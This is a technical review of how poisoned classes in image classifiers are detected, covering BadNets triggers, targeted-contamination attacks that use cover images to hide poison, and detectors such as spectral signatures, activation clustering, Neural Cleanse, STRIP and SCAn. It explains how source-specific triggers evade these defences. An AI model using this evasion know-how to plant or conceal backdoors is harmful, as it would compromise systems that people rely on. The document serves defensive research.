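# Detecting Poisoned Classes with Statistical Decomposition and Higher-Order Feature Statistics

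## Poisoned classes, triggers and the features detectors examine

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on the training data of a machine-learning classifier. An attacker inserts a small number of altered, wrongly labelled examples, and the trained classifier then gives a label of the attacker's choosing to inputs containing a certain pattern, called the trigger. It labels other inputs as it would have without the attack. The class the attacker chooses is the target class. Its training examples are now a mixture of genuine members and planted ones, which makes it a poisoned class. Since 2018, researchers have tried to find poisoned classes by examining the numbers a network computes between input and label. Their methods differ mainly in which statistics of those numbers they use.

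The standard example is the traffic-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* starts with 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. It copies some of the stop-sign images, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changes the label to "speed limit" and adds the copies to the training set. Training adjusts a network's weights to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The plain and stickered stop signs have different labels but look alike apart from the sticker, so unless the network memorises individual pictures, it can fit both labels only by making its output depend on the sticker. The training procedure cannot distinguish this planted pattern from a real one.

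The network poisoned with a yellow square sticker classified 90.3 percent of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a network trained on clean data, and a network poisoned with a flower sticker instead did slightly better than the clean network. A user who tests the poisoned model on held-out photographs will therefore not notice the attack, because none of those photographs has a sticker on it. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, did fall from 88.3 to 82.9 percent with the yellow square. But a user could recognise that drop only by comparing the model with an equivalent one trained on clean data, which they could use instead.

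The attack needs few examples. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) planted 200 triggered images, 0.5 percent of the training set, in a German traffic-sign dataset. The resulting model classified 99.6 percent of triggered images from the attacked class as the target class, and still classified 96.5 percent of ordinary images correctly. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) give the usual names for these two measures. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor, and clean accuracy is performance on all other inputs.

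### Kinds of trigger

A universal trigger is one fixed pattern that works on inputs from every class. If the trigger is the yellow square, the classifier returns "speed limit" for any stop sign or warning sign that carries it. A source-specific trigger is also one fixed pattern, but it works only on inputs from certain source classes, so the classifier may label a stop sign with the sticker "speed limit" but still recognize a warning sign with the same sticker. A sample-specific trigger is a new pattern that a second network generates for each photograph, and the pattern made for one stop sign does nothing when copied onto another. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, call source-specific triggers "partial" and sample-specific ones "dynamic". The term "dynamic" is also common elsewhere.

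A trigger is not necessarily source-specific just because all the poisoned examples come from one class, as they did with Gu and colleagues' stop signs. When Tang and colleagues took their 200 images from a single class, 54.6 percent of triggered images across all classes were still classified as the target class. The attacker must do extra work to confine a trigger to its source class, and this work matters a great deal for detection.

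### Feature vectors and distances between them

A neural network classifies an image in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list from the last layer before the output is the image's feature vector, which has 4,096 entries in the sign classifier of Gu and colleagues. Detectors examine the feature vector because the output layer uses nothing else, so a sticker can change the label only by changing that vector. Gu and colleagues also found direct traces of the sticker slightly earlier in the network, in the last convolutional layer. In a variant of the attack that caused signs with stickers to receive random wrong labels, three groups of units in that layer were active only when a sticker was present.

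To keep the arithmetic small, suppose a feature vector has just two entries, one that rises with the visibility of printed digits and one that rises with the visibility of a white rectangular board. Over the genuine speed-limit signs the mean, $\mu$, is (6, 5). Each entry has a variance of 4, which amounts to a typical deviation of 2. The entries also move together, because a close, well-lit photograph raises both and a dark one lowers both; their covariance, the average product of their deviations from the mean, is 3. The covariance matrix puts these numbers in a table:

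$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now take two new photographs with feature vectors (8, 7) and (8, 3). In ordinary distance both lie 2.83 from the mean. Yet (8, 7) is unremarkable, a slightly clearer picture than average, while (8, 3) combines strong digits with a faint board, which is rare among genuine members of the class. Mahalanobis distance separates the two cases by measuring in units of the data's own spread in each direction:

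$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

It is 1.07 for (8, 7) and 2.83 for (8, 3). The class has a variance of 7 along the diagonal on which both entries rise together and only 1 across it, so a step of the same length counts for much less along that diagonal than across it.

### Two early detectors and their shared assumption

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the examples of each class by a single score. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the feature vectors of one class, subtracts their mean and finds the direction in which they vary most, the top singular direction. An example's score is the square of its distance from the mean along that direction. The defender discards the highest scorers, 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples expected, repeats this for every class and retrains from scratch.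 On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of 5,000 training images each, one round usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst of the main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the share of triggered images classified as the target class still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 percent. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses this score but flags examples well above the mean score instead of fixing the number in advance.

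*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that splits each class in two. It first reduces each feature vector to ten numbers by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation. It then runs k-means clustering with k = 2, which sorts the points around two centres. K-means returns two groups even when there is nothing to separate, so the split has to be judged. One way to judge it is the silhouette score, which is the average over all points of (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is a point's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the other group. The score is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for an arbitrary split of a single cluster. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15,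 above which the smaller group counts as poisoned. They preferred a slower check, in which the defender retrains the network without the suspect group and then uses the new network to classify that group. In their traffic-sign experiment, the new network assigned the original training label to 75 percent of a group of genuine speed-limit signs and to practically none of the stickered stop signs.

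Both methods assume that poisoned examples have different features from the genuine examples in their class, and Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A stickered stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and the network has to distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, so the stickered sign's feature vector should stay close to those of the stop signs. The network never had to learn the differences among genuine speed-limit signs.

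Tran and colleagues state the assumption as a mathematical condition. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ an upper bound on the variance of either the clean or the poisoned group in any direction. Their score is guaranteed to separate the groups, up to a small fraction of errors, if the squared distance between the two means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. With 5 percent poisoned, that is a gap of about 11 standard deviations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constants are loose according to the paper, but it shows that the guarantee requires a larger gap when a smaller share of the class is poisoned.

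The two-number class shows why. Its top singular direction is the diagonal of ordinary variation, so the harmless photograph at (8, 7) gets a spectral score of 8 and the odd one at (8, 3) gets 0. Mahalanobis distance ranks them in the opposite order. A handful of odd photographs would not change the top direction; a poisoned group must be large enough and distant enough to turn it. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, adding poisoned planes to the bird class had a visible effect of this sort, raising the class's top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613.

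The assumption that poisoned and clean feature vectors separate does not always hold. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger as a case where they do not separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained triggered ones. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher. The triggers were found in models that nobody had poisoned, so the result is stronger evidence against the silhouette score than against clustering as a way to find planted training examples. Source-specific triggers are the more serious problem, because they bring poisoned and clean feature vectors close together. To address this, SCAn, the detector of Tang and colleagues, uses information from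 all the classes at once, and Beatrix, the detector of Ma and colleagues, measures how strongly features activate together. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still relies on the older assumption for text classifiers, and begins with a clustering step on the grounds that poisoned samples tend to form compact minority clusters.

### What a defender wants to know, and has to work with

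A defender may want to know whether the model has a backdoor, which class is poisoned, or which individual examples are poisoned. A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. With 15 percent of the speed-limit class poisoned, the two-way split of Chen and colleagues separated stickered from genuine signs without error. But the silhouette score of that class was 0.13, compared with 0.11 when the class was clean, so the score was of little help in deciding whether the class was poisoned. Spectral signatures does not try to identify the poisoned class and removes the same number of examples from every class. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the method removes 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

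A defender who knows which class is poisoned can usually tell whether the model has a backdoor and has fewer examples to search, but must find the poisoned examples themselves to clean the data and retrain. Tang et al. and Ma et al. also aim to detect inputs that contain the trigger after the model is deployed, when cleaning the training data would come too late to stop them.

The defender normally has the training data, access to the trained model's inner layers, and a small reference set of examples trusted to be clean. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume the defender doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. They allow 30 reference images per class. Tang and colleagues tried reference sets from 1 to 10 percent of the training set's size. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need no reference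 set, though users of spectral signatures have to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption in the literature, but they also call access to clean training data unrealistic where models circulate through public repositories, since people who download a model often have none of its training data.

Suppose the speed-limit class has 1,000 training images, 50 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 60 images, of which 45 are poisoned and 15 genuine. Its true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples it flags, 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. Its false-positive rate is the share of genuine examples it flags, 15 out of 950, or 1.6 percent. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, 45 out of 60, or 75 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$,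 which is low whenever either is low; here it is 82 percent. When a detector flags whole classes rather than images, the same measures count classes.

Papers differ in which of these metrics they report, and the choice can greatly affect how good a detector looks when poison is rare. If a training set of 40,000 images contains 200 poisoned ones, roughly the proportions of the German traffic-sign attack, a detector that flags nothing is 99.5 percent accurate. A detector that catches all 200 at a false-positive rate of 2 percent also flags 796 genuine images, so its precision is 20 percent and its F1 about 33 percent.

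## How source-specific triggers hide among normal examples

Poisoned examples stand apart from the rest of their class when the trigger alone is enough to produce the attacker's label. Tang and colleagues measured how often it is enough on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes and 39,209 training images. They pasted a small box onto images from one to ten source classes, relabelled them all as class 0 and trained networks on the result. The table gives the share of triggered images from all classes that the networks assigned to class 0, averaged over five runs.

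| Poisoned images | All from one source class | 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | – |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

Adding source classes raised the rate much faster than adding images of the same class. A likely reason is that a network shown the box on only one kind of sign can partly fit the labels with a rule about that sign, whereas ten kinds of sign have little in common except the box.

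Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class. Even the networks poisoned from a single source class assigned at least 98.7 percent of these to the target. The rate on real signs was much lower, probably because a real sign also contains evidence for its own class. The random images contained no such evidence, so the box determined the label, an effect Tang and colleagues call the dominance of the trigger. This dominance was also visible in the feature vectors of a poisoned network, where triggered signs from two different classes partly merged into one group, separate from the genuine members of the target class. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both depend on this kind of separation.

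### Cover images

To make a trigger source-specific, the attacker adds a second set of images to the training data, showing signs from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Tang and colleagues call these cover images, and call the attack targeted contamination, or TaCT. A network that relies on the box alone will misclassify the cover images, so training pushes it to respond to the box only when features of the source class are also present. *STRIP* (2019), which introduced one of the detectors discussed below, also mentions in a footnote that without correctly labelled triggered images from other classes, the trigger works on images from any class.

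A few cover images were enough to make the trigger work mainly on the source class. With poisoned images at 2 percent of the training data and cover images at 0.1 percent, or about 40 images, the network classified 97.0 percent of triggered images from the source class as the target class, but only 12.1 percent of triggered images from other classes. Raising the share of cover images to 0.5 percent reduced the rate for other classes to 5.7 percent, and with more than 0.7 percent it stayed just under 5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed between 96.0 and 96.9 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for a clean network.

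An attacker might accept a trigger that works on so few inputs because the intended target is sometimes narrow. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked administrator wearing the trigger as the chief executive, but recognises everybody else correctly even if they wear it too. *STRIP* gives two reasons to doubt the threat. An attacker who wants to change the label of particular inputs can perturb them directly without touching the training data, and in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves, the attacker can't alter other participants' classes. Neither objection helps a defender whose supplier provides images of several classes.

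Tang and colleagues projected the target class onto its first two principal components, the two directions in which its feature vectors varied most. The poisoned and genuine images formed separate groups in an attack without cover images, but mingled in an attack with them. The new rule doesn't require this mingling, since a network could learn a separate, strong feature for the combination of box and source class. Tang and colleagues observed it in trained networks, but only in two dimensions. The feature vectors of their traffic-sign classifier have 512, so the groups could still differ in a direction that the plot leaves out. The distance between the groups also varied with the size and position of the trigger.

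### Detectors that try the trigger on other images

Three of the detectors that Tang and colleagues tested against TaCT check whether a pattern changes the labels of many different images. In these tests, about 800 poisoned images came from one source class and made up 2 percent of the data, and 400 cover images came from two other classes.

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) describes a search for the trigger itself. For each label, an optimiser looks for the smallest change that sends images from every other class to that label. A universal trigger makes a very small change sufficient for the target label, so the defender flags any label whose change is unusually small. The defender measures this with an anomaly index, the number of scaled median absolute deviations between the size of that label's change and the median size over all labels. (The median absolute deviation is the median distance from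 the median, which a few outliers hardly affect.) With a source-specific trigger, the search finds no unusually small change, because a pattern that works only on stop signs does not send images from every other class to the target.

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks, using each of the 43 classes as the target with 32 different triggers, and ran the original Neural Cleanse code with its usual threshold of 2. It flagged 89 of the 1,376 target labels, a recall of 6.5 percent. It also flagged 3,096 normal labels, so its precision was 2.8 percent. Since one label in 43 was a target, flagging labels at random would have given a precision of 2.3 percent. In a smaller experiment, they compared five networks whose universal triggers converted different shares of all images. The recovered pattern shrank as that share rose, and it became small enough to count as an outlier at about 50 percent,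 far above the share that TaCT converts.

*Neural Cleanse* anticipated the problem. It proposes searching separately for every pair of source and target class, and reports that this worked on a network for handwritten digits with a backdoor between one such pair. But GTSRB would then need 1,806 searches, one per ordered pair, instead of 43, one per label. The largest face dataset in Tang and colleagues' paper, with 647,608 classes, would need over 400 billion. *Neural Cleanse* suggests a divide-and-conquer search over groups of classes to reduce the extra factor from the number of classes to its logarithm. Tang and colleagues reply that a search with a recall of 6.5 percent can't guide the division. But their figure comes from searches over all the classes at once, and a search over a group of three or four might do better.

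*STRIP* tests inputs one at a time after deployment. The defender blends each input with, for example, 100 random clean images and measures the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when they are uncertain. Ordinary inputs give varied or uncertain predictions, but an input with a universal trigger keeps producing the target label. In one CIFAR-10 test, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001. Blending is a poor test for a source-specific trigger, which needs the features of the source class as well as the trigger pattern. The other image dilutes those features, so the pattern has less effect.

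The size of this effect depends on how often the other image comes from the source class. *STRIP* includes a test on CIFAR-10 in which seven of the ten classes were sources, so most blends kept some source features, and the entropies of clean and triggered inputs differed. But a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to set the threshold, and *STRIP* concludes that the method is not effective against such triggers. Tang and colleagues used a single source class. If the random images are spread evenly over the classes, about ten in 100 come from that class on CIFAR-10 but only two or three on GTSRB, and the entropies did overlap more on GTSRB. They then blended only with images from the source class, an advantage no real defender has. To catch 95 percent of triggered inputs, the detector still had to flag 54.2 percent of clean ones, down from 75.4 percent. Tang and colleagues attribute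 the errors that dilution does not explain to interference between the two blended images, which destroys some of the source class's features even when both images have them.

SentiNet, a 2018 detector, cuts out the region of an image that matters most to its classification and pastes it onto other images. If the region changes most of their labels, it is probably a trigger. Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact location of the trigger box, so it didn't have to find the region itself. SentiNet still failed because the box has little effect on signs from outside the source class, and the triggered images overlapped with clean ones on both of SentiNet's measures.

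### What clustering and the top direction miss

Activation clustering examines the class that contains the poisoned images and does not move triggers around. When Tang and colleagues reimplemented it, the silhouette scores of target classes and normal classes overlapped too much to tell the two kinds of class apart.

The split must have failed because the clean and poisoned groups were too close together relative to their spread. A shortage of poisoned images can't explain the failure. An average GTSRB class has 912 training images, so adding 800 poisoned ones makes the target class nearly half poison, and similar group sizes favour a method that looks for two groups.

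There is less evidence on spectral signatures. Tang and colleagues describe the method as a special version of activation clustering that projects feature vectors onto their first two principal components. They infer that it fails for the same reason, and omit the result for lack of space. Their description is wrong, because Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method scores examples along a single direction and does no clustering.

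The conclusion may still be right, and the paper contains some indirect evidence for it. The top singular direction of a class is its first principal component, which is one axis of the plot in which poisoned and genuine images overlapped. If they also overlap along that axis alone, a score computed from it can't separate them. Tang and colleagues also ran a general outlier detector based on principal components on the target class of a network attacked with TaCT, and it produced many false positives. Neither result is a test of the published algorithm over many models. Such a test would also run into a problem with the removal rule, because a defender who allowed for 800 poisoned images would discard 1,200 images from every class, which is more than an average clean class contains.

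The general limits of a top direction follow from a formula in the appendix of Tran and colleagues. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the class be poisoned, let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance matrices of the genuine and poisoned groups, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between their means. The covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

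The first two terms are ordinary variation. The poison shows up in the third, which adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along the line between the two means. The top direction points towards the poison only if this addition outweighs the ordinary variation in every other direction.

In the earlier example of speed-limit signs with two features, the variance was 7 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Suppose half the class is now poisoned, and the poisoned signs have the same spread as the genuine ones but a mean 3 units away across the diagonal. The groups are then 3 standard deviations apart in that direction, and a line midway between them would put about 93 percent of the images on the correct side. But the total variance across the diagonal is only 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25, which is less than the 7 along it, so the top direction is still the diagonal, where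 the two groups are identical. Removing the images with the highest scores would therefore remove genuine and poisoned signs in equal proportion. The shift would have to exceed 4.9 units to change the top direction, or 11.2 units if 5 percent of the class were poisoned.

A top direction can reveal a poisoned group that dominates the variation within its class, but it can't show that a class is clean, because every class has a top direction and some examples that score highly on it. To test the effect of greater ordinary variation, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one pet class and added car images carrying the trigger. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Ordinary variation of that size did not hide a dominant trigger, so the variety of the genuine images matters only relative to the size of the shift the trigger causes.

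The method can fail on universal triggers too. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) planted a one-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 and found that filtering by the top direction worked with 512 or more poisoned images but failed with 64 to 256. Tran and colleagues had removed nearly all of 250 poisoned images in most of their tests, so the trigger and the network matter as well. In a variant with two different pixels, the poisoned images were indistinguishable from clean ones along the top two directions of the class but visible in another pair of directions, where the feature vectors varied less. These experiments used no cover images, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show that it explains TaCT.

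When the filter failed, it discarded clean images, and the trigger worked more often on the retrained network than it had with no defence. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses a constructed example to show how this can happen. As the clean variance grows, the top direction becomes almost perpendicular to the direction of the poison. The poisoned examples then all score near the middle, so removing the examples with extreme scores can only raise the proportion of poison in the remaining data.

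Hayase and colleagues whiten the feature vectors, rescaling them until clean data vary equally in every direction. This makes the same correction as Mahalanobis distance, and in the two-feature class it would make the 3-unit shift the most prominent one. But whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples alone. If the defender computes it from the mixed class, the rescaling also evens out the variance the poison adds, and the top direction becomes arbitrary. Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small poisoned minority but becomes less accurate as that minority grows. Under TaCT, a GTSRB class contains almost as many poisoned images as genuine ones, too many for the estimator to discount, so a defender has to estimate ordinary variation from images outside the class.

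## Splitting a feature vector into identity and variation

SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), the detector of Tang and colleagues, measures ordinary variation on trusted images from every class, then uses that measurement to judge each class in turn. This makes sense only if images vary in much the same way whatever their class. Tang and colleagues state the idea as a model of the feature vector *r* of an input in class *t*:

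$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The identity component $\mu_t$ is the same for every member of the class, and the variation component $\varepsilon$ is everything that distinguishes one member from another, such as pose or lighting. The defender first subtracts the average of all feature vectors, so both components are modeled with mean 0. The model treats the identities of the classes as random draws from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $S_\mu$, which describes how classes differ from one another. Variation is an independent draw from a second normal distribution, shared by all classes, whose covariance matrix $S_\varepsilon$ describes how members of one class differ.

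In the earlier two-feature example, speed-limit signs, stop signs and warning signs would all have to share the same covariance matrix. A poisoned class has two identities, one for its genuine members and one for the planted images, but both groups vary according to $S_\varepsilon$. SCAn uses a likelihood-ratio test to detect the second identity.

### Origins in face recognition

*Bayesian Face Revisited* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2012) introduced the model to decide whether two photographs show the same person. The method compares the probability of the two feature vectors if they share one $\mu$ with their probability if each has its own. It correctly classified 92.4 percent of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of celebrity photographs. Tang and colleagues reuse the model, the procedure for estimating its two matrices and the formula for a class's identity.

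Tang and colleagues also cite Wang and Tang (2004) for the claim that a face image splits into a between-class part, a within-class part and noise. That paper, *A Unified Framework for Subspace Face Recognition*, instead splits the difference between two face images into a part due to identity, a part due to changes such as expression and lighting, and noise. It is therefore less closely related to their decomposition than the citation suggests. Chen, Cao and colleagues objected to working with differences because subtracting one image from the other can discard information that would separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Tang and colleagues leave out the noise term, assuming that a well-trained network has removed most of it.

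Both papers build on linear discriminant analysis, a much older method for finding directions that separate known classes. It looks for the direction *w* that maximises

$$\frac{w^\top S_b\, w}{w^\top S_w\, w}$$

where $S_b$ measures the scatter of the class means and $S_w$ the scatter of members around their own class mean. $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$ play the same two roles in the newer model, and in both methods a single matrix has to describe the spread inside every class. What the newer model adds is a distribution for the identities themselves, which helps when a class has only a few examples.

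### Why the estimate uses all the classes

Pooling limits how much one poisoned class can distort the estimate of ordinary variation. In the half-poisoned class of the two-feature example, the planted images raised the variance across the diagonal from 1 to 3.25. A defender who measured ordinary variation on that class alone would count the gap between the two groups as part of it. Averaging the variance with equal weight over 43 classes, 42 of which still have a variance of 1, gives only 1.05. With ten classes the average is 1.23, so pooling gives less protection when there are few classes.

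Tang and colleagues go further and estimate both matrices on the reference set alone, then apply them to the training data. Poison can then affect the estimates only if some of it is in the reference set.

Pooling is still necessary because no single class has enough trusted images. In some experiments Tang and colleagues used 1,000 reference images, or about 23 for each class of GTSRB. That is too few to determine the covariance matrix of the 512 features, which has 131,328 distinct entries. A thousand images are not many either, but they give a usable estimate if every class varies in the same way.

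### Estimating the identity of a class

Suppose first that the defender already knows $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$, and wants the identity of a class from *m* of its examples. The mean of the examples is $\bar r = \mu + \bar\varepsilon$, where $\bar\varepsilon$, the average of *m* independent variations, has covariance $S_\varepsilon/m$. Identity and variation are independent, so $\bar r$ has covariance $S_\mu + S_\varepsilon/m$, and the covariance between $\mu$ and $\bar r$ is just $S_\mu$. For normally distributed quantities, the expected value of one given the other is the covariance between them, times the inverse covariance of the known one, times its value:

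$$\hat\mu = S_\mu\left(S_\mu + \tfrac{1}{m}S_\varepsilon\right)^{-1}\bar r = m\,S_\mu\,(m\,S_\mu + S_\varepsilon)^{-1}\,\bar r$$

The defender needs only the mean, because the examples' deviations from their mean depend only on variation. Subtracting $\hat\mu$ from an example gives its estimated variation.

In one dimension with variances $S_\mu = 100$ and $S_\varepsilon = 4$, five examples with a mean of 10 give an estimated identity of 500/504 × 10 = 9.92, and a single example at 10 gives 100/104 × 10 = 9.62. Both estimates are slightly below 10 because identities near the overall mean of 0 are more common than distant ones, so an example at 10 is slightly more likely to have an identity below 10 than above it. If the two variances were swapped, a single example at 10 would give an identity of only 0.38, because nearly all of its distance from 0 would probably be variation.

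For an average GTSRB class, with 912 training images, the estimate would be 9.9996, so the identity is practically the class mean. The correction matters more for MegaFace, a face dataset that averages about six images per class.

Chen, Cao and colleagues derive the estimate differently in their *Supplemental material for "Bayesian Face Revisited"* (2012). They stack all *m* feature vectors into one long vector, whose covariance matrix would have 466,944 rows for an average GTSRB class. Because the blocks of that matrix repeat, they can invert it by inverting only matrices with 512 rows. Their formula has *m* + 1 where it should have *m*, which would change 9.92 to 8.28 and 9.62 to 4.90. Tang and colleagues give the correct formula.

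### Estimating the two covariance matrices

A real defender knows neither matrix and has to estimate them together with the identities. The usual tool for this kind of problem is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and re-estimating the parameters. Tang and colleagues run a variant of it on the reference set:

1. Start from a guess at $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$. Random matrices will do, provided they are valid covariance matrices.
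2. For each class, compute $\hat\mu$ with the current matrices and subtract it from every example to get the variations. This is the expectation step.
3. Set $S_\mu$ to the covariance of the estimated identities, and $S_\varepsilon$ to the covariance of the estimated variations over all the images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrices stop changing.

The starting guess seems to matter little. Chen, Cao and colleagues tried four starting guesses, some of them random, on faces, and accuracy was between 89.3 and 89.4 percent each time. Accuracy was 87.8 percent when they used the plain between-class and within-class matrices without iteration.

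Step 3 is simpler than the textbook update. An estimated identity is uncertain, and full expectation-maximisation takes account of the uncertainty by averaging over all the values the identity might have. Cao, Wipf and colleagues (2013) do this in the *Supplementary Materials* for a later face-verification method, where they take the expected log-likelihood over the whole posterior distribution. The log-likelihood contains squares, and the expected value of a square is the square of the expected value plus the variance. The full update therefore adds to each matrix the posterior covariance of the identity, averaged over the classes or images:

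$$V = \left(S_\mu^{-1} + m\,S_\varepsilon^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

Tang and colleagues leave this term out, as Chen, Cao and colleagues did before them. Both papers call their procedure "EM-like".

The one-dimensional example shows the term's effect. Suppose the reference set contains very many classes with five images each, and the true values are again $S_\mu = 100$ and $S_\varepsilon = 4$. The full update, in which *V* is 0.79, recovers both values. The simplified update converges to about 99.5 for $S_\mu$ and 3.2 for $S_\varepsilon$, so it underestimates variation by a fifth. The shortfall is roughly 1/*m* for *m* images per class, or about 4 percent with 23 images. It would do little harm if it were the same in every direction, because SCAn then compares the classes with one another and a common scale factor cancels.

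In directions where classes differ less, however, say with $S_\mu = 2$ and $S_\varepsilon = 4$, the simplified update with five images per class drives $S_\mu$ to 0 and assigns the whole variance of 6 to $S_\varepsilon$. Real identity differences in that direction then count as variation, which makes a second identity harder to detect. More images per class reduce the problem. With 23, $S_\mu$ is driven to 0 only where it is less than about 13 percent of $S_\varepsilon$.

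The shortcut may measurably reduce performance in face verification. In *Advanced Joint Bayesian Method for Face Verification*, Liang, Ding and Xue (2015) attribute a loss of performance in the model of Chen, Cao and colleagues to its "underuse" of expectation-maximisation. Tang and colleagues do not compare the two updates for backdoor detection.

### Do all classes vary alike?

One can write any feature vector as a class mean plus a remainder, $r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$, so the main assumption is that the remainder has the same distribution in every class. Tang and colleagues call this universal variation and support it with the example that a smile changes different people's faces in much the same way. Traffic signs fit the assumption even better because they are flat and rigid, and most of the variation in photographs of them comes from light, distance, blur and viewing angle. Tang and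 colleagues say they designed SCAn for tasks like these, although they also tested it on CIFAR-10 and ILSVRC2012, which both contain many kinds of objects.

The assumption is less plausible for a mixture of animals and vehicles. A cat can curl up, stretch or hide its legs, while a truck keeps its shape. Suppose that in some direction the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 have a variance of 9 and the four vehicle classes a variance of 1, so that the pooled variance is 5.8. A poisoned group 3 units from the genuine trucks is then 3 of the trucks' own standard deviations away, but only 1.2 pooled standard deviations, and a defender could easily miss it. Clean cats, by contrast, are more spread out than the pooled variance implies, so modelling them as two groups will seem to improve the fit even though nobody has poisoned them.

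A clean class with natural subtypes can also look poisoned. A class of warning signs that included both triangles and diamonds would have two identities. Tang and colleagues found that MegaFace classes containing both baby and adult photographs of the same person scored higher on their test than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones. Lu and Tang (2014) had already objected that a single normal distribution is too simple to cover ageing, make-up, hairstyle and large changes of pose, and that Chen, Cao and colleagues had left this problem unsolved.

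Speech researchers use a closely related model to recognise speakers. *Exploring some limits of Gaussian PLDA modeling for i-vector distributions* finds that the spread of a speaker's i-vectors, which are fixed-length summaries of speech recordings, depends on where that speaker lies in the feature space. The assumption of equal spread therefore failed even though every class was a human voice. I-vectors are not image classifier features, so this result is a reason to check the assumption on images, but it doesn't measure how badly the assumption fails there. A teaching notebook from Brno University of Technology, *BAYa class Assignment 2025* (2025), applies the model to neural network features and describes the assumption to students as "something we make up when defining our model".

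### The normality test

Ma and colleagues used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check whether individual features were normally distributed. About 60 percent of the features failed at the 95 percent confidence level, compared with the 5 percent or so expected if all of them were normal. They conclude that the normal model is untenable for more advanced attacks such as sample-specific triggers.

The failures are expected. In the traffic-sign classifier of Tang and colleagues, the last operation before the feature vector replaces every negative value with zero, and a feature that is exactly zero for many images can't be normally distributed. But the share of failures doesn't measure how far the features are from normal, because with enough images the test also rejects features that are only slightly non-normal.

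SCAn's formula for $\hat\mu$ uses only means and covariances, and it remains the best linear estimate of the identity for any distribution that has them, normal or not. Normality matters more when the defender converts distances into likelihoods and then into a level of confidence that a class is poisoned. A clean class with long tails can produce a large likelihood ratio, just as a class with excess spread can.

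Ma and colleagues also object that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the model represents a second identity only as a second mean. It therefore cannot represent poisoned images that have the same mean as the genuine ones but a different spread. They argue that sample-specific triggers come closer to this case because they make the difference between the means less informative.

### When the reference set is small

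SCAn measures distances with the inverse of $S_\varepsilon$, as Mahalanobis distance does, but the matrix may have no inverse if the reference set is small. Ma and colleagues, for example, give the defender 30 clean images per class, or 300 in total on CIFAR-10. The 300 feature vectors span at most 300 directions. If each vector has 512 entries, the estimated variance is zero in at least 212 directions because the reference set is too small to show any variation there. The matrix then has no inverse, and any departure in one of those directions, however small, would count as infinitely unusual.

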